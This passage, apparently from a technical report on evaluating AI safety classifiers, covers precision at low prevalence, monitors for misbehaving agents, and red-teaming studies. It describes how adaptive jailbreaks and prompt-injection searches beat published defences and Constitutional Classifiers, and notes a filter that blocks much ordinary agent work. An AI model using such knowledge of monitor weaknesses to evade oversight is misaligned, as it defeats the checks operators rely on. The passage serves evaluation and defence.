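Some benchmarks published in 2026 report expected precision at a prevalence below one half. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from an AI agent's early, innocent-looking steps that the agent will later act unethically. It assumes a prevalence of 8%, based on the share of malicious prompts in chatbot traffic, and describes this as a stand-in for the unknown rate at which agents misbehave. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests how soon monitors detect a coding agent's unauthorized actions. It uses a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of misbehaving agents in its larger test set.

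The table shows four of the tested monitors. The last column gives the precision each would have if one case in 1,000 were harmful and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at about 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (*PreAct-Bench*) | 73% | 0.8% | 89% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (*PreAct-Bench*) | 86% | 14% | 35% | 0.6% |
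| GPT-4.1-mini (*StepShield*) | 95% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 847 text patterns (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The text patterns catch 86% of misbehaving agents, but they also flag so many well-behaved ones that an alarm raises the probability of misbehavior only from the prevalence of 8.1% to 8.9%.

Reporting precision at a stated prevalence is better than reporting it for a balanced test, but 8% is much higher than the measured rates of most harms in this section. Even at 8%, which makes high precision easier to reach, no monitor in *PreAct-Bench* met the benchmark's standard of at least 70% precision with at most 25% of unethical cases missed.

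### Screening in two stages

A second check on everything the first classifier flags can greatly improve precision if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each stage has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, their errors are independent, and the operator blocks an input only if both flag it. The combined false-positive rate is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and the detection rate is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, precision rises from 8.7% with one stage to 90% with both.

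But if the second stage also flags half of the first stage's false alarms, the combined false-positive rate is 0.5% and precision is only 15%. Such overlap is likely when both stages were trained on the same examples, since both may wrongly flag the same toxicology question. Even with independent errors, precision would be only 8% at a prevalence of one in 100,000.

Independence between the stages reduces false alarms but also reduces detection. If the stages tend to catch the same harmful inputs, the second misses fewer of those the first caught. An ideal pair would therefore flag the same harmful inputs but different harmless ones.

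Anthropic's final system runs a linear probe on every exchange. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. It flags 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reach the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, but they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence about missed attacks rather than false alarms.

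In this case, adding a cheap first stage to a single classifier mainly reduced computing costs, which fell by about four fifths, partly because of newer models and other technical improvements. The flag rate barely changed, falling from 0.038% to 0.036%.

A first stage that uses little compute can also make a system worse. Felicia and colleagues tested a system in which text patterns made the final decision whenever their confidence was high, and GPT-4.1-mini classified only the uncertain cases. The combined system caught 76% of misbehaving agents with a false-positive rate of 44%, compared with 95% and 5.6% for GPT-4.1-mini alone. The patterns were often wrong even when their confidence was high, and those cases never reached GPT-4.1-mini. If the first stage can only clear an input or pass it on, the second stage can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

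#### People as the second stage

Human reviewers' errors can be more independent of the classifier's, especially if the reviewers see more information. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers who look at flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. Reports of child abuse usually pass through several reviews. According to Levy and Robinson, a platform moderator checks the content, then a national clearinghouse does, and then the police decide what to do. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearinghouse and sent 20,038 to local police forces.

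Human review works best when the number of flags is manageable and the decision can wait. It is too slow to stop a chatbot that replies within seconds from answering a dangerous question. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms may also start dismissing flags out of habit, as Axelsson feared, and miss real cases.

### Judging accounts instead of messages

An operator can also look for a pattern across many messages from the same person. Prevalence is often higher among users than among messages. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. Multiple messages also give the operator more evidence about each person, but they create more opportunities for false alarms. If a harmless user sends 100 messages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

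The operator therefore needs a stricter rule, such as acting only on accounts with seven or more flags. If errors are independent, fewer than one harmless account in 10,000 would reach seven flags. Suppose one account in 1,000 is harmful and sends ten harmful messages, each with a 95% chance of being flagged. The rule would catch nearly all of these accounts, with a precision of 93%.

Now suppose that another one in 1,000 accounts belongs to a toxicology student, and the classifier flags half of each student's messages. Nearly all of these accounts would have far more than seven flags, and precision would fall to 48%. Requiring more flags wouldn't exclude the students without also excluding harmful accounts, because the students' accounts have more flags than the harmful ones. Counting flags averages out random errors, but it doesn't help when the classifier repeatedly misclassifies the same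 person's messages.

This method also depends on harmful people repeating their behavior before they do serious damage. Spammers have to contact many people, so their accounts soon look unusual. But as Levy and Robinson point out, someone grooming a child may talk to only a few people and try hard to seem normal, and a single image from a victim is already a serious harm. The operator must also be able to link a person's messages, which is difficult if people can easily open new accounts.

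OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a short factual summary when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can use the summary for a limited time in the same person's later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that developed over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. These results suggest that context helps ChatGPT respond safely, but they don't include how often it wrongly treats a harmless user as a risk. An incorrect summary could also make errors more likely in later conversations, so those errors would not be independent.

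### Milder responses to a flag

Low precision matters less if a false alarm does the user little harm. Suppose only 5% of the conversations a classifier flags for suicide risk involve someone at risk. Showing a crisis helpline message in every flagged conversation would mean 19 unnecessary messages for each person who might need one, which many operators would accept. Calling the police every time would be much harder to justify. Answering with an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, falls somewhere in between.

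OpenAI lists several milder responses, including calming the conversation, withholding harmful details and suggesting a safer alternative. Levy and Robinson propose warning a child when a conversation starts to look like grooming and encouraging the child to report it. A warning lets someone who knows more about the situation correct the classifier. It is less useful when the user is trying to cause harm. Someone who wants help making a weapon can ignore a warning, so a useful response has to withhold the dangerous information.

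Milder responses don't require two classifiers to make independent errors, but the total harm from false alarms still depends on who receives them. Few people will mind if 500 unnecessary warnings are spread across 500 users, but showing them all to one user may make the service unusable. Levy and Robinson say that accuracy matters even when a platform only refers people to support services, because mistaken referrals may make users think the platform is discouraging legitimate behavior.

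## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can usually tell when a classifier has blocked their request, and can revise it and try again. This violates the last of the five premises behind a test score, that inputs do not change in response to the classifier. A filter that catches 99% of the attacks in a test can still fail against nearly every patient attacker, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

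### Prompts chosen because they passed

A static test uses examples that its designers fixed before they examined the classifier. Let m(x) be 1 if the classifier misses an attack x and 0 if it flags it. For n attacks in the test,

average error = (m(x₁) + … + m(x_n)) / n

This is 1 minus the detection rate. It would predict an attacker's success if attackers drew prompts at random from the same list, but they throw away the prompts that fail and keep the ones that pass. If the classifier stays the same and always gives the same input the same score, its detection rate on the prompts they keep is zero, whatever it was in the test. Their success depends on the worst case:

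worst-case error = the largest m(x) among all the harmful prompts an attacker could find

This is 1 if a single such prompt gets through, and 0 otherwise.

A more recent sample of attacks doesn't solve the problem. Even if a developer retrained the classifier to catch every successful jailbreak from last month, attackers would switch to new ones that it misses. The drift in jailbreaks described earlier was milder because the people writing those jailbreaks weren't trying to evade the detector.

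Worst-case error is probably 1 for every filter on the market, so it is of little use for comparing products. The amount of work it takes to find a prompt that passes is a more useful measure.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If the detection rate is d and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past the classifier is 1 − d^k.

| Attempts | Chance of success, 99% detection | Chance of success, 99.9% detection |
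|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 459 | 99% | 37% |
| 4,603 | over 99.99% | 99% |

A person could type 459 prompts in a day, and a program could send them in minutes. Cutting the misses by a factor of ten makes the attacker's job ten times longer, which is worth having but is not the near-certain protection that "99.9%" suggests. (The model behind the classifier may also refuse, which the table ignores.)

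Real attempts are not independent. Sending one blocked prompt 459 times to a classifier that always scores it the same way is no better than sending it once, and light rewording may not help much. In the extreme case, one attacker in 100 knows a trick that always works and the other 99 know only tricks that always fail. The detection rate is again 99%, but those 99 people will never succeed, however long they try. If attackers learn something from each refusal about what the classifier blocks, however, their 200th attempt has a better chance than their first, and they succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

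Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose the operator closes an account at its seventh flag, as in the rule discussed earlier. With 99% detection and independent attempts, an attacker has a 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, chance of getting a prompt through before losing the account. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 66 accounts. Opening that many is a small obstacle if an account needs only an email address and a larger one if it needs a payment card. A ban does not stop an attacker who gets a working prompt from somebody else.

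### Twelve defences under static and adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

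Nasr and colleagues assumed, as is conventional in cryptography, that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Image-classifier researchers had already learned why this matters, after variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago.

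Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks that involve reading material that may contain an attacker's instructions. The table shows the results for seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

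| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
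| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed only 38 of 97 ordinary tasks with it, compared with 72 without any defence. Some of its resistance therefore came from blocking so much. PromptGuard barely disrupted the agent's ordinary work but gave it almost no protection.

The static attack was even less informative with GPT-5 Mini as the agent, because it never succeeded, with or without these defences. A developer could have added any filter and reported an attack success rate of 0%. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

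These results do not give a miss rate for guard models that look for harmful content, because all four filters look for prompt injection. The three filters whose design is public are also small classifiers. The automated search received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would usually hide. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not set out to measure how hard it was, although the search typically needed fewer than 50 queries in the scenarios where it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. But the comparison shows that a success rate near zero for static attacks is poor evidence that a filter can resist attackers who adapt.

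#### Most attempts failed and every scenario fell

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Yet most submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% succeeded with any of the six models in the competition. MELON therefore stopped about 98% of attacks or more if an operator counts submissions, but none if the operator counts scenarios.

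The average success rate across submissions was also erratic. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to make an attack easier, so the difference probably comes from who submitted and how often they resubmitted variations of attacks that had already worked.

The automated attacks didn't behave like independent attempts either. One failed almost completely at first, then improved sharply after a few rounds of feedback.

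### Developers who test their own defences adaptively

Some developers have since reported much better results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduces a defence and tests it against six adaptive attacks, which succeeded on average 2.9% of the time with one small model and 3.8% with another. The most effective attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, which is the more relevant figure because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

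The six attacks seem fairly weak, however. They succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time against the same models with no defence, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 75% to 100% of the time against undefended models. They also succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, an earlier defence that Nasr and colleagues beat in 96% of cases. The comparison is rough because the models were much smaller than Nasr's version of MetaSecAlign. But an attack counts as adaptive if it responds to the defence, regardless of how hard the attacker tried. As one measure of effort, the paper reports that successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds against the new defence on one of the models, compared with 11 against MetaSecAlign.

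Protection can also depend on the type of attack. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a finished guard for AI agents by rerunning the original attack program against it, with the same limit of three rounds of refinement. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for "specification integrity" attacks.

A newer class of defences checks an agent's planned actions against fixed rules instead of judging whether a text is malicious. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defences against attackers who know the rules. Testers would also record how much useful work the defence prevents and how often it asks the user for permission. The paper warns that without such tests researchers may be repeating their earlier mistake.

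### Red-teaming as a measurement

Developers can also pay people to attack a system, which is called red-teaming, and measure how long they take to get past its defenses. This measurement is informative even when the testers eventually succeed.

Attackers who adapt to a classifier often beat it. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a language model from helping people make bombs. They found existing defences inadequate, and the classifier they built for the task did better in some respects, but attacks still got past it. Several of the same researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for weapons questions.

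#### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues offered testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early prototype, which had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. They chose this goal because an amateur would need help with many steps of a weapons project, and a jailbreak that worked on only one question wouldn't be enough. An answer counted if a language model judged it at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards.

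Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the work, based on usage logs and surveys, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six at half detail, and none had answers to more than five in full detail. But the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

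In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, but all four did so in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed them.

#### Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries

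Cunningham and colleagues later compared the four designs whose flag rates appear in the previous section. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They then divided the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries testers sent.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
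|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got this system to answer all eight questions, even at half detail. Four attacks got the oldest design to answer all eight at half detail, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each.

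The final system's rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the oldest design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the small-then-larger design's rate, they would produce one or none about 48% of the time. The figures are therefore modest evidence that the final system is harder to break than the oldest one, and almost no evidence that it is harder to break than the two in between. This calculation also overstates the evidence by treating vulnerabilities as independent, since one skilled tester can find several.

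For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking guides, and paid up to $35,000. These changes should have made the testers more effective, which makes the low count on the final system more impressive. But Anthropic also paid less than before for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so it may have received fewer reports of them.

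#### Eight questions and one group of testers

According to a footnote in the same paper, testers in the bounty programme found no attack on the small-then-larger design that produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The testers' hundreds of thousands of queries had not revealed what these experts could do, because the testers are only a sample of possible attackers, just as the prompts in a static test are only a sample of possible prompts.

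The questions are also a sample, and a different choice could have changed the result considerably. In the prototype test, jailbreaks succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a partial one would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reasoning about amateurs only partly addresses this objection, since someone with some training might need help with just one or two steps.

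Grading errors can make the count too high or too low. Many of the best reports on the prototype exploited the marking scheme, for instance with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points but had little practical use. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this bug, but a real attacker could still have exploited it.

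Still, red-teaming can measure how long it takes to find a working jailbreak, which a static test can't. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their best probe on about 7,000 old attack conversations, and about 1.4% produced a harmful answer without the probe flagging it. Operators can use this attack success rate to choose between probes, but not to estimate how long the next working jailbreak will take to find.

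#### An automated attack

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the final system. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers, using about $330 and 660,000 queries. The announcement doesn't name the version, so the result may not apply to the January system.

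The price is misleadingly low because the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts exempt from bans. If only a tenth of its queries had been flagged, and the company had closed each account at its seventh flag, the attack would have used up more than 9,000 accounts. AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges each interaction separately may not stop this kind of attack.

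### Whether a high cost is enough

Few developers claim that their classifiers are unbreakable. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak is much less dangerous if it takes a lot of work to find. An automated grader told its testers whether an answer was good, but someone actually making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company can also investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and it can retrain the classifiers when a new attack comes to light, as it did after the bypass reported in June 2026.

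Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. One lowered its accuracy from 74% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32%.

Sharma and colleagues add a simple model of a weapons project with many steps. They assume that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others, and otherwise gets partial information. If every step required a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But this result depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. With five independent tries per step, the chance of getting a detailed answer rises to 99% at each step and 90% for all ten. The attacker would still have to recognize the good answers, which is harder without a grader.

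In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributed such increases to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak. AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

An obvious weakness of relying on cost is that attackers can choose whichever model is cheapest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI made the estimates by automatically combining known jailbreak techniques and trying them on four leading models.

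| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

An attacker who would accept any of the four would pay $58, and spending another million dollars on Fable 5's classifiers would not change that price.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can give a misleading estimate of an attacker's costs. If $1,000 turns up 100 minor variants of one trick, the average is $10, but an attacker might spend hundreds of dollars before finding the first. FAR.AI therefore estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak. Its automatic grader also missed 21 of 85 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had labelled harmful, so that model may be cheaper to break than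 the estimate suggests.

The $14,000 is also not what a skilled attacker would pay. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test deliberately left out attacks that adapt after each refusal. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that obtained help with cyberattacks.

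Only one person has to bear the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Once it is public, novices can copy it, as the users of JailbreakChat did, until the company notices and blocks it. The protection gained by making jailbreaks expensive to find therefore depends partly on how fast the company responds. A well-funded group could also afford $14,000 for a private jailbreak, which the company might take much longer to notice.

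The argument for making attacks harder is stronger when only the best-guarded models can do the dangerous task, because an attacker then has no easier model to turn to. That advantage lasts until a less well-guarded model can do the task too.

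## Estimating error rates on live traffic

Once a classifier is in use, its operator can sample what people send, have reviewers label it, and count the classifier's mistakes. This avoids relying on the test designers' guesses about live traffic, although the reviewers still need a definition of harm. The main difficulty is that harmful content and false alarms are both rare, so the sample has to be very large or very well chosen.

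### How large a sample has to be

Suppose reviewers check n harmless inputs and find that the classifier flagged none of them. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives an approximate 95% upper bound:

f ≈ 3/n

An operator therefore needs about 6,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms to show that a false-positive rate is below 0.05%, or about 9,500 if there is one false alarm.

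Sharma and colleagues found about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which is compatible with a true increase of 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. Even if they had found none, they could only have concluded that the true increase was below 0.06 points.

These formulas assume that errors are independent. If 6,000 inputs came from 300 people, and the classifier flagged either all or none of each person's inputs, the effective sample size would be only 300 and the upper bound would be 1%.

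Detection rates are harder to measure because the sample has to contain harmful inputs. If one input in 100,000 is harmful, finding 100 of them by random sampling means labelling about ten million inputs. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Even then, if the classifier had caught 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 82% to 95%.

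Language models can label much faster than people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels more than a million items a day, so ten million would take about ten days. But a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about 10,000 of those ten million as harmful, and correctly mark at most 100. People could recheck every marked item, but they would not see the harmful items the model missed.

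### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

Many operators have people review flagged items, which measures precision. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million inputs and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful. Its precision is 40%. Its false-positive rate is about 0.06%, because 600 flags were wrong and nearly all of the million inputs were harmless. When harm is rare, estimating the false-positive rate this way takes much less work than labelling thousands of random inputs.

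The review provides no information about misses. The detection rate is 80% if the unflagged inputs include 100 harmful ones and 10% if they include 3,600, but the reviewers would have seen the same 1,000 items in both cases.

User reports on social media reveal some of what a classifier misses, but Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. People don't report many harms, especially when they are looking for the content. A chatbot user who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report the answer.

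### Sampling by score band

A more efficient method is to label some inputs from every range of scores, but a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Each harmful input that reviewers find then stands for all the inputs it represents. In this invented example, the classifier flags scores of 0.9 and above:

| Score | Inputs | Labelled | Harmful inputs found | Each stands for | Estimated harmful inputs |
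|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 900 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 900 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 221 | | 700 |

The estimated detection rate is 400/700, or 57%. A random sample of 3,200 inputs would probably have contained only two or three harmful ones, too few to estimate that rate reliably.

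The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, where none of the 900 labeled inputs was harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share is 3/900, or 0.33%, which allows for 3,000 harmful inputs among the band's 900,000 and a detection rate as low as 11%. To show that the band contains fewer than 100 harmful inputs, the operator would have to label about 27,000 inputs from it and find none harmful.

Score bands therefore work well when most missed harms score just below the threshold, but badly for a jailbreak that the classifier confidently scores as safe. Using a different kind of detector to choose some low-scoring inputs can help. For example, windowed perplexity would have helped with the SAA prompts that MTK missed.

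Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The chance of sampling an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

and the estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance. The constant ensures that even items with very low scores can enter the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, this increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

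Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which using the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with unchanged scores, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights. Making the scores less informative widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average. Even these scores distinguished violating items better than chance, so the simulation did not test harms for which nearly all violating items score low. For such harms, most samples would contain no violating items and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional sample would give one that is far too high.

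### Correcting a prevalence estimate

An operator who already knows a classifier's error rates can estimate prevalence from the flag rate without labelling more traffic. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical screening tests. Researchers now also apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). With prevalence p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the flag rate is pd + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

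p = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

If a classifier flags 1.5% of traffic, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated prevalence is (1.5 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.56%.

The correction fails if the error rates on live traffic differ from those in the test. If the false-positive rate is 1.4% instead of 1%, the true prevalence in this example is 0.11%. If the detection rate is 45% instead of 90%, the true prevalence is 1.1%. We can't tell from the flag rate alone which is right. Detectors with thresholds set on curated prompts often missed their target false-positive rate by far more than 0.4 percentage points.

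If the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the flag rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative results with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when d and f are close. With a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by ten points.

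The correction can't produce a useful estimate when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the example of a language model that checked AI agents for faults and caught only about a fifth of them. The model reported no faults in one set of conversations, but this result gave no information about how many there were. The paper also calculates that if such a checker reported faults in 10% of cases, the true share could be 29% to 56%.

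Pinterest applies the correction only when it is likely to matter, for instance when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates from human labels on part of the same daily sample, because a separate set of examples may be easier or harder than what users see. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, experts check the items that most influence the estimate before the company treats the rise as real.

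Human labelling can change too. The measured prevalence of nudity and of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise largely to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

### Shadow deployment

Operators can test a classifier on live traffic before letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this in a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a similar trial before each full launch of a new automated moderation tool. Human reviewers check the tool's logged decisions on current posts, rather than only on the older posts it learned from.

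Shadow deployment solves the problem of unrepresentative harmless inputs, at least for the period of the trial. Traffic in December, for example, may contain less coursework than traffic in May. The logs still need labels, and reviewers who check only the flagged inputs won't find the harmful ones that the classifier missed.

The trial also leaves out people's reactions, since users never notice the classifier. After launch, some will rephrase blocked requests, and attackers will start looking for prompts that pass. Meta therefore continues to monitor how many actions a tool takes, how many people appeal and how often those appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, for example by sending a sample of the tool's recent decisions to human reviewers.

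### Testing in time order

A developer without access to live traffic can use dated examples to simulate the passage of time. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *TESSERACT* for malware detectors, some of which had published F1 scores as high as 0.99. They argued that such scores were often inflated because researchers used unrealistic mixes of malicious and harmless apps and split their data without regard to time. If a researcher shuffles three years of apps before splitting them, the detector can learn from malware that appeared after the apps it is tested on, which would be impossible in practice.

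Pendlebury and colleagues set rules for the mix of apps and the order of training and testing, built a tool to apply them, and used it to test three Android malware detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. They also compared ways to slow the decline in performance, such as active learning, in which people label selected new examples for retraining. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even when retrained. A single average can hide this inconsistency, so a developer should report results for each period.

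Piet and colleagues' nine-month test of a jailbreak detector used the same principle. The principle is harder to apply to a guard model, because the underlying language model may have been trained on text about a jailbreak before the guard's own training began. The test examples should therefore be newer than all of the model's training data, not just the examples used to turn it into a guard. Even a correctly ordered test assumes that inputs will keep changing at roughly the same rate as in the past. A detector that lost five points over nine months could lose far more in a week after a new kind of attack is published.

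Arp and colleagues ended their survey of security research by repeating Sommer and Paxson's call to look outside the closed world. Time-ordered tests make the data more representative, but they are still laboratory tests because the developer chooses which dated examples to collect.

### Finding kinds of misuse that nobody listed

Sampling can measure known harms, but reviewers with a fixed list of categories may label a new harm as safe. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in *Clio* (2024), groups conversations by content without needing a list of harms. It works as follows:

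1. A language model describes each conversation, for instance by its topic or the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal information.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions are close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups nearby descriptions.
4. A language model summarizes each group, and another checks the summary for private information.
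5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from broad topics such as writing help to specific ones.

Analysts could compare these groups with a classifier's flags. If the classifier had flagged nothing in a group of conversations about forging medical certificates, the analysts might add a new category. Many flags in a group about chemistry homework would suggest false alarms. To estimate an error rate, the analysts would still have to label a random sample of the conversations.

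Clio's privacy protections make very rare misuse harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, explains that Clio removes groups with few conversations or users, and gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If one conversation in 100,000 involves some new harm, a million conversations contain about ten such cases, too few to form a visible group. Five million would contain about 50, which would meet the minimum only if Clio put all of them in the same group. Clio can also miss misuse when the model writing its descriptions takes a disguised request at face value and describes it as harmless.

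### What platforms must disclose

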